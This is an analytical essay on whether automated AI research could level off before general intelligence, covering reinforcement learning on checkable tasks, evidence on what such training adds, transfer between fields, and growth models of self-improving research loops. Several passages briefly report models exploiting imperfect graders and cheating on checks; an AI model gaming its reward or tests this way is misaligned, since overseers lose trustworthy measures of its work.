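# If automated AI research levels off before general intelligence: what it would mean for safety

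## What would it mean for automated AI research to level off before general intelligence?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automated AI research, opens by quoting that passage.

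A less familiar possibility lies between the present and Good's explosion. AI systems might take over all routine AI research, use up the improvements that today's methods allow, and still fall short of general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do nearly all the cognitive work people do, including work it was not trained on. At that plateau, more automated research of the same sort would add little to the systems' general ability, although costs might keep falling and particular skills might keep improving.

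Automated AI research may not level off before general intelligence, and much of the newest evidence suggests that it won't. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that every ability the company could measure was still rising along the same curve.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts as a large neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right fragment more probable. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts,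 programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls such systems "grown more than designed". He means that repeating one simple optimisation step with a vast amount of computing power produces something whose overall workings nobody can fully describe.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For early chatbots, the scores came from human preferences. Progress in mathematics and coding now relies on tasks that a machine can grade (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or "training on checkable tasks".

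Suppose a model is asked to write a function that sorts a list of dates. It writes sixteen versions, reasoning in writing before each one. A test suite runs every version on a few hundred lists whose correct order is already known, so no person needs to read any of them. Five versions pass. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning and code behind those five more likely and the rest less likely.

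An RL environment is a set of such tasks, together with the tools the model may use and the automatic checks. Building one is laborious. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites the supplier Mechanize, which describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to patch one failure observed in a frontier model. But AI is starting to do this work. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, an employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have built alone.

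### What AI research consists of

Toner and colleagues divide the work of improving these models between two jobs. Research engineers write and debug the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, look for efficiency gains, and build datasets and simulated environments. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results, and decide which ideas should get the company's limited computing power.

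A machine can check much of this work. Tests can show whether code works, and a researcher can judge a new dataset by training a small model on it and seeing whether the score goes up. Modest new ideas can also be checked, such as a change to the training procedure that should reduce prediction error. Anthropic tests each model it releases on a small version of this kind of research. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, so Claude only has to search for faster code.

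Other parts of the job are harder to handle this way, such as choosing a problem worth working on, deciding whether to believe a result, and knowing when to give up on an idea. In June 2026, Anthropic still saw these choices as the area where people had the advantage.

A related division, which matters more for a plateau, is based on what the research tries to change. Current frontier models share a paradigm: a large neural network is pretrained on text and other data, then trained by reinforcement learning. In-paradigm research keeps this approach and improves the data, the training tasks, the efficiency or the scale. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes most of the field's history this way. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and enlarge it again. The exceptions he names are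 the Transformer, the network design behind today's models, and mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on any given input. Anthropic says ideas of that size come years apart.

Paradigm search is the search for a different way of learning or reasoning. One example is a system that keeps learning from a handful of experiences throughout its working life, as people do. Early tests may not show the value of such ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, dates the multi-layer perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. Computers were far too small for most of that time. A machine that kept only the ideas that worked well on the hardware of the day would probably have discarded the perceptron.

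The boundary between one recipe and the next is partly a matter of choice. Chan and colleagues give the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 as examples of "novel paradigms", whereas the recipe described above already includes the reinforcement learning that produced them. If a recipe is defined narrowly, a plateau could end with the next new training technique. The wide definition makes the scenario a much stronger assumption, because it requires every refinement of pretraining and reinforcement learning to stop yielding gains.

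### If machines do all the research, are they not already general?

The scenario seems contradictory, because AI research is among the most demanding intellectual work, and a system that does all of it would appear to be generally intelligent already.

In this scenario, machines fully automate only the part of AI research whose results a machine can check. For example, thousands of AI agents might propose changes to a training method and test each one in a small trial run. Changes that lower prediction error or raise a test score go on to a larger trial, and the system discards the rest. An agent that makes no progress only wastes some computing power, because the check rejects its work and another attempt begins. Such a system could build one generation of models after another even if none of its agents could find their way in an unfamiliar field or recognise a promising idea before it scored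 well. It would automate research within the current paradigm but leave the search for new ones roughly unchanged.

A serious objection to the plateau scenario is that even routine research raises unforeseen problems, and a system that could handle all of them, at great speed and in millions of copies, might well be inventive enough to find the next paradigm too. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants divided on a closely related point. Some thought it self-evident that AI with great skill at AI research would succeed at many other tasks, while others expected that each new field would need its own costly collection of data. The answer depends largely on how many examples a system needs to learn something new (its sample efficiency), and on how far a field relies on slow trial and error, where researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. The plateau scenario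 is much less plausible if the systems that automate AI research learn quickly from little data and can do their trial and error in simulation.

The checkable part of research can also grow. Anthropic has found a way to score one small piece of research judgement. It took real working sessions in which a researcher had followed a false lead, showed models only what came before the mistake, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. If developers can do the same for larger and slower decisions, they can train models to do more of a scientist's job. A plateau requires this expansion to stop before it reaches the judgement needed to find a new paradigm.

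### Four outcomes

The research loop closes when AI systems can do all in-paradigm research without people, so that each generation builds the next. We can distinguish four outcomes after that point.

| Outcome | In-paradigm research | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| The loop never closes | People remain necessary for some steps | Grows at a pace that those steps limit |
| The loop closes and levels off: the plateau | AI systems do all of it, and the gains run out | Stops short of general intelligence |
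| The loop closes and leads to general intelligence | AI systems do all of it | Reaches human breadth, including new kinds of work |
| The loop closes and runs on to superintelligence | AI systems do all of it, and keep improving | Far exceeds people's in every field |

Toner and colleagues describe two ways AI research could remain only partly automated. The first follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Anthropic has seen a mild case of this, with Claude now producing so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. In the second, which the workshop report calls the expanding pie, each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that only people can do yet. The pace of progress would be manageable under Amdahl's law but could be very fast with an expanding pie.

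The scenario most similar to a plateau in the same report is a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but the results are too small to drive further growth. A fizzle comes from diminishing returns, which economists express with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A plateau could also occur because the method itself has a ceiling, however little effort it takes to get there.

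One of Anthropic's three possible futures is a stall that comes earlier than the plateau, before AI systems can carry out the full cycle of AI research themselves. In this future, the trend flattens near the abilities of mid-2026, perhaps because good research judgement does not come from more data and computing power, and a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, is needed. Anthropic includes this future for completeness and considers it unlikely.

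Whether a levelled-off system falls short of general intelligence depends on what "AGI" means, and authors disagree. Some would call such a system AGI, on the grounds that a chain of models, each training new skills into its successor, can in time learn almost anything, even if no single model learns quickly. Pachocki uses the term for something closer to a product when he writes of giving everyone "a personal AGI". The definition adopted at the start of this report is based on ability with unfamiliar work. By that definition, a system that performs a thousand jobs after training for each of them, but does badly at the next one until its makers have built a training environment for that job, has not reached general intelligence, though it could still put a great many people out of work.

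### Why the difference matters

The largest companies are planning on the assumption that AI will learn to improve itself and will keep doing so. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher, able to set its own questions, by March 2028. Pachocki ranks this first among the company's priorities. He believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but has chosen not to because self-improvement and automated safety research seem more urgent. He also expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development.

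Safety policy relies on a similar expectation. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) lists the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the EU AI Act among the documents that treat self-improving AI as a key concern. According to Reed, the companies' own safety rules shifted during 2024 and 2025 from monitoring whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own to monitoring whether it could do AI research. He calls rapid growth in every ability after automation "almost the default story of AI progress", but he does not believe it. He thinks most skills need practice on real problems, which a data centre cannot supply from within, so policy that concentrates on what happens inside AI companies may have the wrong focus. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, urge governments to get a clear view of automated research inside the companies at once, since an explosion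 could happen faster than ordinary lawmaking.

On this point Chan and colleagues have the better case, even if a plateau is coming. Progress before a plateau could look much like progress before an explosion, and the difference would show up first in the companies' own results. Reed's argument is more relevant to what to prepare for afterwards. A government that expects general intelligence within months of full automation will make emergency plans, but a plateau could last for years, with very capable and very uneven systems in wide use and no reliable way to predict when they will be replaced.

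In a well-known forecast from May 2026, Clark put the chance at 60% or more that AI research with no human involvement would arrive by the end of 2028. By this he meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and he thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a year or two. In the same essay, he argues that AI may not need radical new ideas to automate its own development, and a successor built with existing methods would meet his definition. His 60% therefore covers a plateau as well as general intelligence and superintelligence, though it is sometimes mistaken for a forecast of when general intelligence will arrive.

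## Why might training on checkable tasks stop short of general intelligence?

In an automated research loop, models would learn most of their new skills by training on checkable tasks, so a limit on what that training can teach would probably limit the loop too. In a closed loop, AI would choose the skills and build the training environments itself.

### How a loop could write its own tasks

Suppose an AI system reviews the current model's failures and finds that it often leaves broken spreadsheet formulas unfixed. The system collects ten thousand working spreadsheets, damages one formula in each and keeps the originals as an answer key. A few lines of code check whether every figure in a repaired sheet matches the original. The model attempts each repair sixteen times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Once the model repairs nearly every sheet, it has little left to learn from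 them. The next model, which is better with spreadsheets, makes harder tasks by damaging three formulas at a time across linked files.

Checkable tasks take little work to make when the answer comes first. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues made database exercises this way. A language model wrote a query, the researchers ran it to get a correct result, and a model then wrote a question to fit the query. Researchers can also combine existing problems into harder ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the answer to one problem becomes an input to the next. After training on linked pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of linked triples, compared with 40% without that training.

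Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI progress, has estimated how many tasks a company could afford to train a model on. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $12 billion a year, so three months cost $3 billion. If a large model costs $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) that it writes, this budget pays for 300 trillion tokens. If the model makes sixteen attempts at each task and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, a task takes about 320,000 tokens, and the budget covers roughly a billion tasks.

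The number of tasks the same money covers falls quickly as tasks get longer. If each attempt takes a million tokens, which is plausible for a substantial piece of software work, it covers about 19 million tasks. The estimate also ignores the cost of writing the tasks and discarding faulty ones. But people could not write even 19 million tasks by hand, so automating the writing would remove a constraint.

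Nesov suggests that largely automating this work might deserve the name "prosaic RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It is prosaic because the models keep acquiring skills while the learning algorithm stays the same. After ten rounds, a model might be superhuman at thousands of tasks and still need a new set of exercises, with an answer key, to master the next one. In an older, much stronger sense, RSI means that a program rewrites its own algorithm. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, complains that the conflicting definitions have caused a lot of confusion (METR, 2026). Some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement, and others only for strong feedback.

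### How much can a pass or a fail teach?

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can get from the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Early on, finding out which of some 100,000 possible tokens comes next gives it up to about 16 bits of information. Later, when it can guess most of them, the figure drops to around 3 bits. In training on checkable tasks, the model has to write a complete attempt before it learns anything, and a pass or a fail gives it at most one bit. That is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token for a 10,000-token attempt, and a millionth for a million-token attempt.

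An attempt yields at most one bit of information, and it yields that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, failure is expected, and the average attempt yields about 0.011 bits.

Nesov's billion tasks, with sixteen attempts each, would therefore provide at most 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes. On Ord's figures, pretraining a model the size of GPT-4 provided about 30 trillion bits, nearly two thousand times as much. Ord suspects that this shortfall will make the skills learned through reinforcement learning narrow. Pretraining on the whole internet taught models thousands of things their makers never had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning tends to make a model very good at whatever it practises. DeepMind's Go program, for example, was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe.

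Bits differ in value, as Ord acknowledges. Knowing whether a proof works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Developers can also award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. And a very small change to a model can have a large effect. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model, which had only been pretrained, alongside its reinforcement-trained version on 120 competition maths problems. The base model wrote the solutions, but wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%.

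So a few well-placed corrections can have a large effect while requiring few bits. This works because pretraining had already supplied the other 96% of the solution. Ord's limit seems serious for skills that pretraining barely covered, but minor for others.

### Skills the model almost never gets right

The usual training methods compare a group of attempts at the same task. If all sixteen fail, there is nothing to reinforce, and if all sixteen pass, there is nothing to correct. When a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

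1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

This is almost 100% at p = 0.5, about 15% at p = 0.01 and 1.6% at p = 0.001. So at a success rate of one in a thousand, the model learns nothing from about 98 of every 100 groups.

If a model rarely succeeds at a task, a company can pay for more attempts. At Nesov's prices, an attempt of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents, so if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each success costs about $200, which is affordable if the skill is valuable. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, each success costs $200,000. If the task requires an idea that the model would never write down, paying for more attempts doesn't help.

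Making a task easier to approach can help a model learn it when ordinary training fails. Sun and colleagues built programming puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players design factories that sort robots. They wrote the puzzles in a new notation so that the solutions could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none, even with 128 attempts per puzzle, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help. The researchers then gave credit for each test a program passed. This soon stopped helping too, but the model had improved enough for them to switch back to pass-or-fail training. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

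The result refutes the idea that a model can never learn what it can't already do. But the method depends on scoring partial success, which is possible for programs but not for many other kinds of work. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which finds problems just beyond a model's limit, shows the model a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so its teacher would have to be a person, or a copy of itself with much more time to think.

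A model can also practise the parts of a task separately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If practice raises accuracy on each step to 70%, the model solves it 17% of the time. The researchers trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on chains of up to five. Accuracy on the chains closely followed the product of the step accuracies. Some individual skills got worse, though, because training maximises the average score, even if a rare skill declines as a common one improves.

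### Does training create abilities or bring them out?

Training on checkable tasks may only bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. If so, even a billion tasks would make the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. Researchers have been testing this since early 2025, mostly by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model however large k gets.

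*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest school-maths problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses didn't explain the result. Distillation, in which a model learns from the solutions of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

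Later studies have mostly confirmed this on standard mathematics. In an experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, training raised the share of competition problems solved at the first attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%. But when allowed 256 attempts, the models with and without this training both solved about 61%.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the ones they had started from and divided each gain into three parts. The first came from finishing within the permitted length, and the second from being right more often after finishing. The third, which Yang calls reach, came from problems the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries, minus the problems only the starting model could solve. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had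 solved, and only 3.5% of those wins held up. However, the starting models had already learned from stronger ones, which probably left less for training to add.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show how such a ceiling can arise. They taught versions of a small model to solve puzzles in an invented arithmetic by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Each method suits one of two types of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, versions taught both methods scored at least 95%, mainly because they learned when to use each. Versions taught only one stalled at roughly 50% or 60%, and none came up with the other method.

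There is also good evidence that training can create new abilities, including the Manufactoria result. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved. The share of BoxNet problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, although the same measure fell on most of the maths tests. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's sixteen answers to the same question. But sixteen answers is a small sample, and Cheng and colleagues prove that a model could widen its range just by using its existing rare strategies more often.

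The two sets of results are easier to reconcile when researchers know exactly what a model saw in pretraining. To ensure this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained tiny models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved only first-attempt accuracy. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised success within 128 attempts both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, in the best case by 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were far too hard gave no such benefit. The models also needed some earlier exposure to any new subject matter. Later training could build on it when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but failed when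 it made up 0.1% or none.

On this account, training on checkable tasks can extend a model's abilities step by step, starting from something it can already occasionally do. A loop could take many such steps, since each improvement brings slightly harder problems within reach. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend a similar approach of regularly retesting the pool of problems and training on those the model solves only sometimes.

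In nearly all the successful cases, however, the harder problems were longer or denser combinations of familiar operations. Results are much worse when a problem needs a different kind of idea. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on maths problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings after reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in a programming task about bouncing balls. Training carried over to tighter containers and new combinations of moving parts, but much less to special starting positions that make the motion repeat perfectly.

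I expect a loop built on this method to make a lot of progress in directions it has already started in and to find few new ones. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many used short training runs, so they are weak evidence about what training at the largest companies can do.

### Do skills carry over to other fields?

Practice in one field often improves performance in others, and where it does, a loop would need far fewer tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles raised algebra scores by 29.1% and geometry scores by 22.3%. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics alone carry over to other subjects, while gains from imitating worked solutions mostly don't.

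How training in one subject will affect performance in others is hard to predict. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training raised the average puzzle score from 9% to as much as 24% but made coding worse. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems, and on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about 20 points on a maths benchmark whichever of four subjects it was trained on, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless it was trained on logic and puzzles.

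*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many kinds of training can improve a model's maths. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with no correct answers to check against. Its score on a standard maths test rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost the same as the 79.8% it reached after maths training. Training on just 1,000 requests produced most of the gain.

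A thousand conversations are too few to teach a model competition mathematics. Pretraining had presumably already taught it the mathematics, and almost any reinforcement made it use that knowledge more dependably. This kind of transfer is commercially valuable, but it is widest in subjects that the internet covers well. We can't tell from these experiments whether a model that has practised a million office tasks would be good at a job that people have hardly written about.

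### Work without a reliable check

Much valuable work has no answer key. For such work, developers can train a second network, called a reward model, on a large set of human preferences and use it to score responses. Yin and colleagues used a reward model, and it worked well for conversation. On a benchmark where a judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the base model won 4.3% of the time. Training on maths problems with an answer check raised that to 29.9%, while training on chat requests with the reward model raised it to 61.2%. Adding more checkable questions did not close the gap, as a model trained on 46 times as many won only 30.3% of the time.

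This considerably weakens the claim that reinforcement learning works only on mathematics and code. But the final judge in that benchmark was a language model, and the grader had learned from preferences that people could form by reading a reply. Nobody can tell by reading a research plan whether it will be worth five years' work. Where a grader is only roughly right, long training also pushes a model towards whatever the grader wrongly rewards. Reed notes that even in programming, where checks are supposed to be good, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test.

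Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that grading the individual steps as well as the result reduced cheating and made the reasoning more sound, but they could do this only because they had a correct version of every step. Advice can also be checked in hindsight, as in Anthropic's test of research judgement, which scores a model's advice against how a real session turned out. The same method could in principle work for sales, medicine or management, but it would require records of many real decisions and their results.

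### Is the necessary data outside the data centre?

Reed thinks companies don't have those records and can't make them. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that an AI improving itself in isolation would keep getting better at its tests while falling short in the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

He assumes that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that this applies to AI. As evidence, he cites the uneven abilities of current models, since a system can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. The experiments on transfer partly support him. Practice on the exact task matters less than he suggests in mathematics and coding, but it seems to matter in fields where pretraining gave the model little to build on.

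Reed's next premise is that companies lack the material for practice, because the internet is full of writing about work but has few records of the work itself. Software is the main exception, because the text of a program is the product. Reed thinks AI for most other jobs is where coding models would have been if the internet had never existed. He guesses that building coding models without it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

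This argument is persuasive for negotiation, politics or war, but his example is poor. He observes that Claude can write good-looking advice about the board game Dominion without being very good at the game. Dominion has a rulebook and a winner, so an automated research loop could write an environment for it and have the model play itself millions of times. Much office work is harder to check than Dominion but easier to check than diplomacy, and more of it will become checkable as more of it passes through software that keeps a record.

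Reed adds that better sample efficiency would not help, because a model that learns ten times as much from each example still learns nothing if it has no examples. This is correct about what a model can learn before its release. But a person starting a new job has no examples either, and manages by learning quickly in the first few months. The premise therefore depends on whether AI can learn on the job.

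Reed then rules out simulation, for two reasons. Automated researchers can't grade a skill that they don't yet understand. And some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them. This second point, which Reed borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is probably the strongest part of the essay, because no increase in intelligence or computing power can reveal information that doesn't exist yet. But it applies only to work whose success depends on other people's choices. Whether a bridge will stand or an algorithm will run faster doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, although engineers may still need physical tests.

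Reed concludes that the data for most skills will come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time. That follows if his premises hold, but it is a conclusion about speed, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. Companies are already selling their models, and he expects they might take over whole industries one at a time or hire workers to wear cameras. One reader of the essay replied that firms would start with the industries where deployment is easiest, and that a model's ability to generalise might then jump at some threshold, much as it did in the Manufactoria experiment.

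His argument also treats AI research as an exception. An AI company is its own customer for code and experiments, so it has real problems and real results in-house. Automated research could therefore succeed completely while the models' other skills lag behind, which is very close to the plateau scenario. Unlike a plateau caused by the learning method, this one would gradually end as businesses shared their data, without anyone having to discover a new paradigm.

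### Could models learn on the job?

Continual learning means a system keeps learning skills from its own experience after release. A good enough version would answer most of the objections above, because a model that could learn a new job by doing it for a few weeks would not need anyone to build a training environment for that job first.

Current models can already use whatever is in the text in front of them, such as a company's style guide or the notes from last week's meetings. A longer working memory would let them use much more within the current paradigm, but it probably wouldn't produce deep skill. A model can read the rules of chess and a hundred annotated games without becoming a strong player, because reading them doesn't change its parameters.

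Changing the parameters for each customer is harder. Millions of people use the same copy of a model's parameters, so the developer would have to attach a small separate set to each account. That is feasible for light training, but less so for the long training that produces expert skill. The system would also have to invent exercises and checks by itself, on the customer's premises, and learn from far fewer attempts than training in a data centre allows.

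Automated researchers might find a better learning algorithm that avoids these limits. Reed doubts it, because he thinks they could not tell a good algorithm from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. I think he underestimates how much a laboratory could learn from invented problems. Sun and colleagues created a field of problems that no model had encountered. Automated researchers could create thousands of such fields, hold some back, and measure how many examples each candidate algorithm needs to become competent. An algorithm that did well on invented fields might still do poorly in real ones, but the test would at least reward fast learning, which today's benchmarks seldom measure.

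An algorithm that learned as quickly as people do would be a new paradigm, so finding it would end the plateau even if companies had not collected the data that Reed considers essential.

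## When does a self-improving research loop speed up, and when does it fade out?

Each improvement in AI software makes automated researchers more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier improvements. An automated research loop speeds up if the first effect is stronger and fades out if the second is.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought imagines a fixed set of chips running a single AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.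 If instead each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third just over one. In theory, an endless series of such doublings fits into eight months.

Economists describe the same contest with an equation. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much work a given set of chips can do with it, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

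growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become scarce. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate unless the company adds researchers.

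A company with human researchers can raise L only by hiring. Once software does all the research, L rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of L, and adjusting the constant, gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so the tipping point is r = 1. In Forethought's two examples, r is about 0.6 and 1.7.

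A fading loop can still produce large gains. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take about ten months. The tenth doubling takes 14 months and the twentieth takes 23 years. For most of the first year, outsiders would have trouble telling this loop from an explosion.

When r is above 1, the equation implies that software reaches infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that it also depends on a hidden assumption that the time between model generations can shrink towards zero. Each model has to finish training before it can work on the next. If that always takes three months, a company gets four generations a year, however good its researchers are, and growth can be extremely fast but not infinite.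 Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can now last three months or more. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much time this can save.

### Estimating r from past progress

The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each field, they compared the growth in the number of people publishing papers with the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the tipping point. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and the first two extend below the tipping point, where the loop would fade.

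Averaging across the fields, Chan and colleagues get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If A starts out doubling every four and a half months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. They infer that diminishing returns alone would not prevent an explosion if r stays this high and no other bottleneck appears.

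The λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, but the pace depends on λ as well as r.

A more serious problem is that companies were buying far more chips during the years these estimates cover. Some software improvements, such as the Transformer, bring large gains in big training runs and much smaller ones in small runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If the extra chips made some of the software gains possible, r would be lower in a loop with a fixed number of chips.

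Other errors would mean that the true r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools for the model to use. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius. Economists tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year, so it may not hold at all when the research workforce grows a hundredfold.

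### What if there is a ceiling?

The equation sets no upper limit on software progress. Even when r is below 1, software keeps improving, though more and more slowly. But there must be a limit to how much a given set of chips can do, and a particular method may reach its own limit much earlier. The simplest way to include a ceiling, K, is to multiply a constant growth rate by (1 − A/K), so that growth slows to zero as A approaches K. This gives an S-shaped curve called logistic growth.

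Suppose software quality starts at 1, the ceiling is 1,000 and the initial growth rate is 1 a year, which means that software gets about 2.7 times better in the first year. Reaching 900 takes 9.1 years, or 11 months if automation makes research ten times as fast. Automation gets software close to the ceiling much sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling.

The slowdown is hard to see early on. When software has reached 100, a tenth of the limit, its growth rate is still 90% of what it was at the start. At the original speed, software takes another 4.4 years to reach 900, which is long enough for people to notice the slowdown and adjust, but at ten times that speed they have about five months.

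This is why r is a poor guide to whether a plateau is coming. Researchers estimate r from past improvements, which can't reveal a limit that nobody has reached. According to Cunningham and colleagues, software progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the computing time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700, which is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency. The record would look almost the same whether five more doublings were available or fifty. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible first.

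Some parts of AI software have known limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% efficiency, perfect ones would only double the speed. Automated researchers will probably help most where results are easy to check, and a lot of that work is optimisation of this kind. This could lead to a "growth spurt", in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then stalls on the components that AI is worse at improving.

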